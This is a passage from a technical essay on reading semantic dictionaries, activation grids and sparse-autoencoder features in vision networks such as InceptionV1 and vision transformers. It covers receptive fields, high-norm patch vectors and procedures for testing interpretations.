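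This is good evidence that channels are better units than random directions, although the experiment used AlexNet and tested only for concepts on a fixed list. *Feature Visualization* reports a similar impression of InceptionV1, where random directions often seem meaningful but less often than channels do. Neither result shows that channels are the best possible units, since directions chosen for their clarity could be better.

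The choice of units affects only the dictionary. A rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so a grid that uses the plain dot product has the same best pictures before and after the rotation. In the example, the vector's dot product with itself is 25 in both cases.

### A cell is not a patch

Each cell of an activation grid takes the place of a small square of the photograph, so it is natural to assume that its picture describes that square. The layer actually responds to a much larger area. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of this area, the receptive field:

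*r* = 1 + Σ (*k*ₗ − 1) · *S*ₗ, summed over all layers up to the chosen one

Here *k*ₗ is the width of layer *l*'s window, and *S*ₗ is the distance in input pixels between neighboring positions in the layer before it. When several branches run in parallel, the one with the widest field determines the result.

InceptionV1's first layer has a 7-pixel window, so its receptive field is 7 pixels wide. The layer's positions are two pixels apart, so the 3 by 3 pooling window that follows adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of 11. The next convolution and the next pooling layer add 8 pixels each, which makes 27. After that, the 5 by 5 branches add most of the width, with 32 pixels each in mixed3a and mixed3b, 64 in each mixed4 layer and 128 in each mixed5 layer.

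The table applies the formula to the window sizes and distances that Szegedy and colleagues list for InceptionV1. The photograph is 224 pixels wide.

| Layer | Distance between positions | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 8 pixels | 59 pixels |
| mixed3b | 8 pixels | 91 pixels |
| mixed4a | 16 pixels | 171 pixels |
| mixed4d | 16 pixels | 363 pixels |
| mixed5b | 32 pixels | 715 pixels |

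The cell in the upper left corner of mixed4d covers 16 by 16 pixels, but its receptive field extends about 181 pixels in every direction from the cell's center. The field reaches about 189 pixels into the photograph, or 84 percent of the photograph's width and height. At a position near the middle, the field includes the entire photograph. In principle, the kitten can affect the activations in every cell on the puppy.

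In practice, most of the influence on an activation comes from near the center of its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim explain that central pixels have more paths through the network to the activation than pixels near the edge of the field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve and takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field.

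Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared the measured and theoretical receptive fields of channels in two networks similar to AlexNet. They chose the photographs that activated a channel most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different patch of 11 by 11 pixels in every copy. The change in activation showed how much each patch mattered. For the network trained on ImageNet, the measured field in the first pooling layer was 18 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical width of 19. In the last pooling layer, it was only 70 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 195.

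If the same ratio applied to mixed4d, the measured field would be about 130 pixels wide, or eight cells. This is a rough guess because InceptionV1 has a different design, but it shows why a cell over plain grass beside the puppy might contain an ear.

The same method can check a single photograph. The viewer covers the area inside the cell, then areas outside it, and compares the activations. The table shows an invented result for a grass cell whose top entry is the floppy ear channel.

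| Covered area | Activation of floppy ear channel |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 |
| The cell itself | 180 |
| The puppy's ear, two cells away | 50 |
| Background of the same size, also two cells away | 190 |

The ear causes most of the response, although it lies outside the cell. Without the last row, the viewer couldn't rule out that covering any area of that size would have the same effect. Repeating the test with different kinds of patch, such as gray, blurred and random, also helps, because a patch's own edges may activate or suppress a channel.

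A small change is harder to interpret than a large one. If both of the puppy's ears activate the channel, covering one may make little difference because the other is still visible. The viewer should then cover both.

One set of 5,000 copies is enough to check every entry in a layer's dictionary for that photograph, because each run gives the activations of all channels at all positions.

### Padding at the borders

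Receptive fields also extend beyond the edges of the photograph. Where a window extends past the edge, the network fills the missing places with zeros, called padding. InceptionV1 subtracts the average color from its input, so in the first layer the zeros look like a plain area of that color. In later layers, they look like an area where no channel responds.

In mixed4d, only about 27 percent of the corner position's theoretical receptive field lies inside the photograph, and the rest is padding. The share at the center is only 38 percent, but there the padding lies in the outer part of the field, where pixels have little influence. Near the border, padding can be right beside the cell. A channel might then respond to the artificial edge where the photograph ends, and the cell's picture would show something that isn't in the photograph.

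One check is to crop a new square from the original photograph so that the object is farther from the border. Moving the frame by a multiple of 16 pixels keeps the object aligned with the positions of mixed4d. Its activations should then move one cell for every 16 pixels, apart from the effects of the border and the new surroundings.

If the activations at an object change a lot when the image is reframed, something other than the object contributed to the response. It could be the padding or newly included scenery, so the viewer should try several frames before blaming the padding.

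### Weak detections that look complete

Optimization usually produces an extreme example of what a channel responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthetic pictures usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. A dictionary entry might therefore show a complete wheel even if the photograph contains only a curved shadow that weakly activates the channel.

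A weak response may even have a different cause from a strong one. For example, if the picture for the ResNet-50 channel described earlier showed snow, a dictionary could put it beside a photograph of a dog.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) labeled several ranges of a channel's activations separately and found that the highest and lowest activations tend to get different kinds of labels. Using the same method, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) found that some ranges get unspecific labels, such as "sky or blue", and that most channels share these labels. An entry with a very short bar may therefore indicate little more than a blue background.

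The bar in a semantic dictionary compares a channel's activation with those of the other channels at that position, but not with the activation that the channel's own synthetic picture produces. Printing that activation too would help. If the picture produces 6,000 and the photograph produces 100 at that position, the photograph activates the channel less than 2 percent as strongly. Measuring the pictures takes one run per channel and doesn't need repeating for new photographs.

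Another option is to synthesize a picture that activates the channel moderately, which Geirhos and colleagues mention in connection with a different problem. But far more images produce an activation of 100 than one of 6,000, so the starting noise would determine more of the picture. It is simpler to use photographs that activate the channel about as strongly as the entry.

Activation grids can exaggerate in the same way. Scaling the cells by vector length shows which vectors are short, but not whether an object is complete. If half an ear produces a vector in nearly the same direction as a whole ear, the cell may show a whole ear where the image has only half of one.

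### Another route through the network

A synthetic picture and a photograph can both activate a detector strongly but for different reasons. The picture might activate it through patterns in the earlier layers that photographs rarely produce. The picture would then be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs, even if it looked convincing.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the output classes of InceptionV1. They chose classes because it is clear what each one should respond to, unlike with hidden channels. If the network processes a picture synthesized for the class "airplane" the way it processes a photograph of an airplane, the two should produce similar activations in the layers before the output.

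The researchers picked ten classes at random and synthesized ten pictures for each. They compared the activations in every layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rank in the same order and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They rescaled the results so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

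Suppose the correlation in some layer is 0.30 within a class and 0.20 between classes. A correlation of 0.21 between the synthetic pictures and photographs of their class would then give a score of 0.1.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the actual scores were around 0, meaning that pictures for a class were no more similar to photographs of that class than photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

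Semantic dictionaries and activation grids show pictures of hidden channels or whole activation vectors, and the test included neither. The pictures for mixed4d might do better because fewer layers separate them from their target, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether synthetic pictures score badly just because they look unlike the photographs in ImageNet. They repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, a newer version of ImageNet and a set containing only things outside ImageNet's classes. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than synthetic pictures were to photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject or source is evidently not enough to explain the low scores.

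But these collections also consist of photographs, which usually show an object in front of a background, while synthetic pictures often repeat parts of an object across the whole image. The test compares activations position by position, so this difference in layout lowers the score even when the same channels respond. Photographs of different classes aren't penalized in this way. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much of the result comes from layout.

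Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from ten output classes of one network, but the result is still a good reason for caution. They recommend using the pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence, such as dataset examples.

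A similar test for a mixed4d channel could compare its synthetic picture with photograph crops that strongly activate the channel, using the average activations in mixed4a to mixed4c. Random crops would be the baseline. If the picture is no closer to the strongly activating crops than the random crops are, it probably activates the channel through different earlier-layer features than those photographs do.

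An inaccurate picture could still pass this test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a detector that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant. The same concern applies to Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, which imitates the activations of real photographs in the earlier layers and so should do well on this test almost by design.

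### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem about what anyone can learn from synthetic pictures. They treat a detector as a function *f* that assigns an activation to every image. In the ideal case, optimization finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. They ask whether this is enough to predict *f* for a new image.

Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest values gives an error of at most half the range. According to the theorem, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error unless the viewer already knows a lot about the function.

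The proof uses pairs of functions with the same extremes but different values in between. For example, two channels might respond to an ear in a series of photographs that show more and more of it.

| Visible part of the ear | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0 | 200 |
| Half | 0 | 400 |
| Three quarters | 200 | 400 |
| All | 400 | 400 |

Channels A and B could have the same synthetic pictures, one with a whole ear and one without. A very slight slope in the flat stretches of their response curves would make each extreme unique. When half the ear is visible, channel A's activation is 0 and channel B's is 400, its maximum. A viewer who guesses 200 is wrong by 200 for both channels, and any other guess is wrong by more than 200 for one of them. The viewer also can't tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

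The theorem covers neural networks in general, including trained ones. Knowing that the function never falls as its inputs increase doesn't help either, since that is true of both channels in the example. Full prediction is always possible for a constant function or a straight-line function of a single input, but InceptionV1 has 150,528 inputs. A viewer who knows that the activation changes only slowly from one image to the next may be able to tell which extreme it is closer to.

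Dataset examples have the same problem, because two functions can also reach their highest values on the same five or ten photographs. Photographs from the middle of the activation range help more, because they show some of the values that the extremes don't determine. In the example, a single photograph of half an ear would distinguish the two channels.

The theorem is consistent with the experiments in which people predicted activations from synthetic pictures more accurately than chance, because it only rules out a guarantee of correct predictions. For each function that a viewer predicts correctly, there is another with the same pictures that the viewer would get wrong, but the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces each kind. Most channels in networks trained on photographs may respond as people expect. The early experiments also made the task easier by using photographs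 with extremely high and low activations.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a viewer has no known way to tell in advance which kind of channel a picture belongs to. This is true of a picture viewed on its own, but if people predict a random sample of a layer's channels well, that is reasonable evidence about the rest of the layer. The theorem therefore supports testing interpretations more than it supports abandoning the pictures.

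It also suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 channels of InceptionV1 for which they had results from human participants. They started from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned as optimization began. Channels with smaller turns were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right since only one of the two measures supported the idea.

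All of this assumes that nobody has altered the model to make its visualizations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues show that someone who can alter a model can change its visualizations while keeping its behavior on photographs almost the same.

### How reliable a detector has to be

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which introduced these displays, says that for such interfaces to be effective, "we must trust the story they are telling us". Trusting a semantic dictionary requires that channels have a fairly consistent meaning across photographs and that feature visualizations show that meaning accurately.

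The article argues that many channels of InceptionV1 meet these conditions. The researchers synthesized the pictures without a learned prior, looked at photographs across a range of activations, and used diverse pictures to search for other meanings. They acknowledge that some channels are polysemantic and that adversarial examples can fool individual detectors as well as whole networks.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* responds that thinking of a channel as a detector can be useful even if it sometimes misfires, and that finding the misfires can be interesting. This is convincing for a floppy ear channel that occasionally responds to a folded towel. The label "floppy ear" still predicts most of the channel's responses, and its response to the towel might explain a strange classification.

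The reply works less well for channel 55 in mixed4e. Cars are one of the things this channel regularly detects, so its response to a car isn't a misfire. A viewer can recognize a misfire only by knowing what the channel normally responds to, and a single picture may not show that.

The article also proposes a stricter standard, that the information on display should not lead users to wrong conclusions about the model. Lucid's semantic dictionary doesn't fully meet it, since it shows a polysemantic channel the same way as any other. A simple improvement would be to mark entries whose diverse pictures or photographs show unrelated things.

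### A procedure for checking a reading

Suppose a viewer points at the puppy's head, sees a floppy ear as the top entry, and concludes that the channel detected the puppy's left ear. The viewer can test this conclusion with the following steps.

1. **Write down a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.** For example, covering the ear will reduce the activation by at least half, while covering an equally large area of background will reduce it by less than a tenth. It is important to do this before looking at more evidence, because almost any result can seem to fit an interpretation afterwards.
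2. **Look at the channel's other responses.** Compare its diverse pictures with photographs from several activation levels, including the level of this entry. If some of them show cars, write a new prediction that takes this into account, but keep the old one on record.
3. **Cover parts of the photograph.** Cover the ear, the rest of the cell and some areas outside it, and compare the results with the prediction. If the position is near the border, repeat the test with the ear farther inside the frame.
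4. **Try new photographs.** Collect ten pairs of similar dogs, one with floppy ears and one with pointed ears, and predict which dog in each pair will activate the channel more. Someone who guesses will get at least nine pairs right only about 1 percent of the time. Using dogs in both photographs matters, because otherwise a channel that responds to dogs in general would also pass.
5. **Test the effect on the output, if the reading includes one.** To check whether the ear helped the network choose "Labrador retriever", set the channel's activation to zero at the relevant positions and run the remaining layers again. Pasting an ear into another photograph is a further test, as in the experiment with the baseball and the whale.

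An activation grid has no single channel to measure, so in the covering test the viewer can compare the whole activation vector before and after covering, using cosine similarity and length. For new photographs, the viewer can predict which of two positions will have a vector more similar to the original vector.

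## Making the displays for vision transformers and sparse features

Semantic dictionaries and activation grids both rely on the assumption that the numbers at one position mostly describe the nearby part of the photograph. This is roughly true for InceptionV1, but it is not guaranteed for vision transformers, which many recent models use instead of convolutional networks. The channels in vision transformers are also hard to rank, so researchers often replace them with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

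### Patches and attention

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each one into a vector. ViT-B/16, a common medium-sized design, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, the same layout as mixed4d, and each patch vector has 768 numbers. The network adds a code for each patch's location to its vector. It also creates a vector that belongs to no patch, called the class token, which many models use to make their prediction.

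Every layer then updates all the vectors. In the attention step, patch *i* collects information from the other patches:

*h*ᵢ ← *h*ᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *Vh*ⱼ

Here *h*ᵢ is the patch's vector, *V* is a matrix of learned weights, and αᵢⱼ is the share of attention that patch *i* gives to patch *j*. The shares add up to 1 and depend on what the two vectors contain. Real models run several of these sums side by side. A small network then changes each vector separately.

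Suppose a patch of sky gives 80 percent of its attention to patches on an airplane. Most of what the layer adds to the sky patch's vector then comes from the airplane. The term *h*ᵢ preserves the patch's own content, but later layers can cancel it. Any patch can attend to any other, at any distance, even in the first layer. A grid cell therefore shows what the vector at that position contains, which may have little to do with the pixels there.

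### Background patches that describe the whole photograph

In some models, certain patches lose much of their own content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) measured the length of patch vectors in the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on photographs without labels. Most were shorter than 100, but 2.37 percent were longer than 150. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as the rest and mostly belonged to patches of uniform background that looked much like their neighbors.

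To find out what the long vectors contained, the researchers trained simple linear models to predict several things from a single patch vector.

| Predicted from one patch vector | Ordinary patches | Patches with long vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The long vectors contained less information about their own position and much more about the whole photograph. Darcet and colleagues think the network learns to recognize patches with little useful content and reuses their vectors to store global information.

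This would be very misleading in an activation grid. DINOv2 cuts a photograph 224 pixels wide into 256 patches, so about six of them would have long vectors. If the area of each cell follows the length of its vector, as the 2018 article recommends, those cells would be about ten times as large as the others. The largest pictures in the grid could lie on empty sky and show an airplane that is elsewhere in the photograph. Lucid's semantic dictionary, which opens at the strongest response, might well open on one of these patches too.

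Long vectors would also distort the grouping. A vector ten times as long counts a hundred times as much in a sum of squares, so 2.37 percent of the patches would contribute about 71 percent of the total. Any method that minimizes squared error would mostly describe those patches, unless the code first rescaled the vectors.

### Moving the global information elsewhere

Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by training models with a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch. The network can store global information in them, and the long patch vectors disappear. With registers, DINOv2's score on a test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but the score of OpenCLIP, which relates images to text, fell slightly from 38.8 to 37.1.

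Adding registers this way requires retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten channels in the sixth layer had consistently high activations at the patches whose vectors became long. By moving these activations to other patches, the researchers could move the long vectors too, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart.

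They then moved the activations to a blank vector outside the image. The model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 percent, whereas deleting the activations reduced it by about 20 percent. This is probably the best remedy for someone making a grid, because it works on a trained model and keeps information the network needs. The grid could show the additional vector in a separate cell beside the photograph.

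A viewer can also test whether a cell describes its own patch. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) made two crops of each photograph, one shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically. They compared the class token's attention in the area the crops shared, where the pixels were identical. In the model CLIP-L/14, the pattern of attention to patches with long vectors moved by an average of 4.4 patch widths, compared with 1.3 for other patches.

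### Which models have the problem

Model size doesn't reliably predict whether a vision transformer will produce long vectors. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found none in the smallest DINOv2 model they tested, but did find them in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3, which is trained on labeled images.

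Long vectors do not always contain global information either. In PVT-b2, a transformer that reduces the resolution from stage to stage, they predicted the ImageNet class less accurately than ordinary vectors (63.5 percent compared with 69.3) but predicted the patch's position perfectly. It is therefore worth testing what a model's long vectors contain before hiding them.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) argues that long vectors mainly carry background texture. Removing the five most active SAE features from these vectors changed the later patch vectors by only 0.31 percent, compared with 48 percent for registers. But the researchers used the small DINOv2 model and counted the longest 2.37 percent of its vectors as outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that such vectors in this model predicted the class about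 as well (57.0 percent) as ordinary ones (55.6 percent). Varma and colleagues probably studied ordinary background patches, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about large models.

Removing the long vectors may not be enough. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch whose vector was most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the labeled object. It did in 42.7 percent of photographs for a vision transformer without registers and 41.5 percent for one with them. The figure for a ResNet was 68.4 percent, using the average of all positions in place of the class token.

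Shi and colleagues blame the training labels, which identify the object but not its location. Attention lets the many background patches absorb information about the object. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the share rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Mixing information between patches evidently helps the network, even though it makes a grid harder to read.

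The test shows that a vector of normal length can still describe something elsewhere in the photograph. It considers only one patch per photograph, so it doesn't measure how many cells would be misleading. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises a related concern about attention maps. If the class token gets most of its information from registers, a clean map over the patches may reveal little about where that information came from.

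### From channels to sparse features

The vectors that pass between a transformer's layers can contain negative numbers, so sorting their channels by activation doesn't give a list of what the network detected. An SAE provides a list that is easier to sort. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, train theirs on patch vectors. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder turns a patch vector *h* into feature activations *z*, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation *ĥ*:

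*z* = σ(*W*ₑ(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *W*ᵈ*z* + *b*

*W*ₑ and *W*ᵈ are tables of learned weights, and *b* and *c* are constant offsets. The function σ removes negative values, and in some designs it keeps only the largest activations. Training makes *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping most of the activations at or near zero. With *d*ₖ as the column of *W*ᵈ for feature *k*, the decoder's output is a sum:

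*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

This has the same form as the sum behind the original semantic dictionary, with learned directions *d*ₖ in place of the channel directions *e*ₖ. The 2018 article said that a dictionary could use directions other than channels, and an SAE supplies them. An SAE usually has far more features than the layer has channels, but only a few are active at once. For CLIP-B/16, Ro and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features, 32 times the number of channels. On average, about 30 were active per patch, few enough to show them all.

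A two-channel example shows what the encoder has to do. Suppose *b* is zero and the features have these directions.

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Ear | (1, 0) |
| Fur | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Grass | (0, 1) |

A patch with an ear activation of 2 and a fur activation of 3 has the vector (3.8, 2.4). The two channel values don't correspond to either feature. Taking the dot product of the vector with each direction doesn't recover the activations either, because it gives 3.8 for ear, 4.2 for fur and 2.4 for grass, although the patch contains no grass.

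The encoder therefore needs weights that differ from the directions. For ear, the weights (1, −0.75) subtract the part that comes from fur and give 3.8 − 1.8 = 2. For fur, the weights (0, 1.25) give 3. For grass, the weights (−1, 1) give −1.4, which σ sets to 0. With thousands of overlapping directions, the encoder can only approximate this separation.

### Building an entry for one patch

To build a dictionary entry, the code runs the encoder on the chosen patch vector, discards the features with an activation of zero and sorts the rest by activation. If every feature's direction has length 1, its activation is the length of what it adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*. This avoids one problem with ranking channels, whose scales may differ. The entry should also show the length of *h* − *ĥ*, the part of the patch vector that the features miss.

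The pictures are usually patches from real photographs. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) made them for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that Sharma trained to recognize 70 families of aircraft. The same method works on this network because its final stage has 49 positions with 768 channels each. Sharma's SAE has 8,192 features. For each feature, the code ranks all positions in the test photographs by activation and saves the top 50 patches along with the full photographs.

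The full photographs matter even more for a transformer. A small crop of sky beside a dictionary entry would suggest a sky feature, but the full photographs might all contain an airplane.

Some of Sharma's features have a fairly clear meaning, such as the struts between a biplane's wings. Others are still somewhat polysemantic, even though the SAE explains 99.8 percent of the variance in the activations. One responds mainly to the housings under a wing's flaps but also to various parts of the fuselage. Another responds to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, and its top patches all come from Boeing 737s. Labeling it "landing gear" would hide the possibility that it detects one family of aircraft.

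Ro and colleagues provide a way to mark features that depend on the wider photograph. For each feature, they take the five photographs that activate it most, shift the crop by one patch and measure how far the feature's activations move relative to the content. In CLIP-B/16, the activations of 17,329 features mostly stayed with the content, while those of 7,247 did not. These unstable features had an average combined activation of 83 at patches with long vectors and 1.7 elsewhere.

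Removing the stable features reduced the score for outlining objects and materials from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the unstable ones barely changed it (26.0). A dictionary meant to show what is at a position could therefore list the stable features first and the others under a separate heading. It shouldn't discard the unstable ones, since they can contain useful information about the class. In a higher-resolution version of CLIP, removing the stable features raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7 to 82.9 percent.

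### How well examples explain a feature

Chiaburu and colleagues tested how well words could explain SAE features. A captioning model described each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over each photograph. A language model took the captions and activations for five photographs and proposed an explanation of what the feature responded to. It then used this explanation to predict the activations in ten other photographs, five of which activated the feature strongly. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

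Across 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and dataset, average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, although every SAE explained at least 89 percent of the variance in the patch vectors. In one combination that scored 0.35, shuffling the captions reduced the score to about −0.01, so the captions carried information. Other common measures of SAE quality did not predict this score, so a good result on one of them is weak evidence that people will understand the features.

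The researchers acknowledge that a low score could also result from the captions, which lose visual detail. Their survey of people covered only two features, for "branches" and "water". On the 14 images suitable for comparison, scores for people and the language model had a correlation of 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This supports the automated score but doesn't establish how closely it follows human understanding.

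The main results compare SAEs with one another, so they don't show whether the features are easier to understand than channels. The paper cites three studies that found an advantage over channels, but these concern language and protein models. It also cites several that found SAE features unstable or fragile. An SAE dictionary for a vision model should therefore have a control, such as the same prediction test run on channels or random directions.

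Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested explanations of features by giving a multimodal model, GPT-5.6-Terra, an explanation and two photographs and asking which photograph activated the feature more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall but had very different activations for the feature. The table shows some of the results for DINOv3, where guessing would give 50 percent.

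| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strong examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strong and weak examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Strong and weak examples with edited pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The examples contain useful information, but the judge still got about a quarter of the answers wrong even with the best explanation. The test also excluded features that were active on many photographs or often active in the background, so the results may be too optimistic for a dictionary that includes every feature. The judge was a model, which makes the test easy to repeat but a less certain guide to how human viewers would do.

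The edited pictures in the last row show the effect of weakening or strengthening a feature. For one feature, the strong examples could have suggested a pale tail, a tail in a certain pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which narrowed the possibilities. Adding such pictures to the examples improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and vision model, usually by one or two percentage points.

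### Whether changing a feature has the expected effect

To make these pictures, Gu and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by a factor γ at the patches where it is most active:

*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1)*z*ₖ*d*ₖ

Setting γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting γ = 2 doubles it. The formula starts from the original vector instead of the SAE's approximation, so the edit doesn't introduce reconstruction error. A separate network then converts the edited patch vectors into an image.

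Changing a patch feature moved its measured response in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time. For features of the class token, which the researchers changed through combinations of patch features, the figure was 87.0 percent. The patch result is a weak basis for trusting an individual entry, though part of the error may come from the network that draws the image.

*SALVE* instead tests how features affect the predicted class, using an SAE applied to the whole photograph rather than to each patch. Its network distinguishes ten classes, including churches and petrol pumps. As expected from the feature's label, suppressing the main church feature reduced accuracy for churches almost to zero and had little effect on the other classes.

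Another feature, for towers, had both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps among its strongest examples. Removing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but barely changed it for churches, though a viewer might expect churches to be affected most. The model could probably still recognize churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. The pictures correctly showed what activated the feature but not which class depended on it.

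*SALVE* also tried a method that edits the network without SAE features, and that method suppressed classes about as well. So a successful edit is good evidence that a direction affects the output, but not that an SAE found a better direction than other methods would.

Sharma describes controls that would suit a semantic dictionary. He blurs the patch where a feature is active and compares the effect with blurring a random patch. He also sets the feature to zero and compares the result with removing a random feature. Because the SAE's approximation of the vector could change the prediction by itself, he also passes the vector through the SAE without removing anything. He tests only eight features, chosen partly because they were easy to interpret. He concludes that the evidence for a class is often spread over several features and regions.

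### Whether another SAE would find the same features

An SAE feature's number identifies it only within that particular SAE, whereas channel 484 in mixed4d is the same channel for everyone who uses the same copy of InceptionV1. Another SAE trained on the same model could number the features differently, split a feature into several or fail to find it. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, warn of the last two problems and treat SAE features as candidates rather than established parts of the network.

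In their own experiments, they tracked features of the class token as a vision transformer trained. They trained separate SAEs for different layers and stages of training, then matched features by how similarly those features ranked the same photographs. Features changed layers mostly early in training, and those in deeper layers settled sooner. This is encouraging for displays of finished models, but the experiments measured changes in the network, not differences between SAEs trained on the same network.

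The matching method could also test those differences. One could train two SAEs on the same patch vectors from different random starting weights, then look for each feature's best match in the other SAE. A feature with 24,576 possible partners will have a fairly good match by chance, so the test needs a baseline, such as the best matches after shuffling one SAE's activations across patches. The dictionary could then mark features that reappear. Until then, anyone who publishes an entry should also publish the SAE's weights, because others can't reproduce the entry without them.

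### Labeling patches with words

Models that handle both images and text can also label each patch with a word. CLIP places images and phrases in a shared space, so the code can compare a patch vector with the vectors for words such as "dog", "grass" and "sky" and print the closest one. Shi and colleagues credit MaskCLIP with showing that this can outline objects without training on outlines. They also cite several studies in which vision transformers matched patches to text less accurately than ResNets did, despite being better classifiers. If the sky patch contains information about the airplane, its label may be "airplane".

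Models that write answers about images allow a more direct method. Their patch vectors pass through the layers of a language model, whose final step converts a vector into probabilities for the next word. Applying that step to a patch vector gives a list of words for the patch. The model learned to apply this step to vectors from its last layer, so the words may be unreliable for vectors from earlier layers.

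SAE features can also have labels. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on patch vectors from the eighth layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Another model writes a short label for each feature based on the patches that activate it most. The system then groups the features by the meaning of their labels into 64 clusters, such as "Human" and "Apparel". When someone asks a question, it chooses relevant clusters, finds the patches where they are most active and strengthens the information at those patches.

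This raised the model's score on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, from 78.5 to 81.6. With a different model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, some scores rose but the counting score fell by 8.3 points. The gains suggest that the clusters help find relevant patches, but they don't establish whether individual labels are correct, since the system also trains other components.

Unlike pictures, words let a viewer search a million patches for "wheel" or count how many photographs contain it. Their main drawback is the loss of detail that the 2018 article warned about. The results of Gu and colleagues give some idea of how much is lost. Strong examples led to better predictions than text in all eight of their comparisons. The advantage was less than one percentage point on ImageNet, where the classes are broad, but between 1.2 and 5.9 points for birds and cars, where small visual differences matter.

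The same model wrote the descriptions and used them to make the predictions, so the loss can't come from one model misreading another's descriptions. But the model might have written poor descriptions, and better ones could reduce the loss. A word is often enough to find the right patches for a broad category, but the viewer still needs the example patches for finer distinctions.
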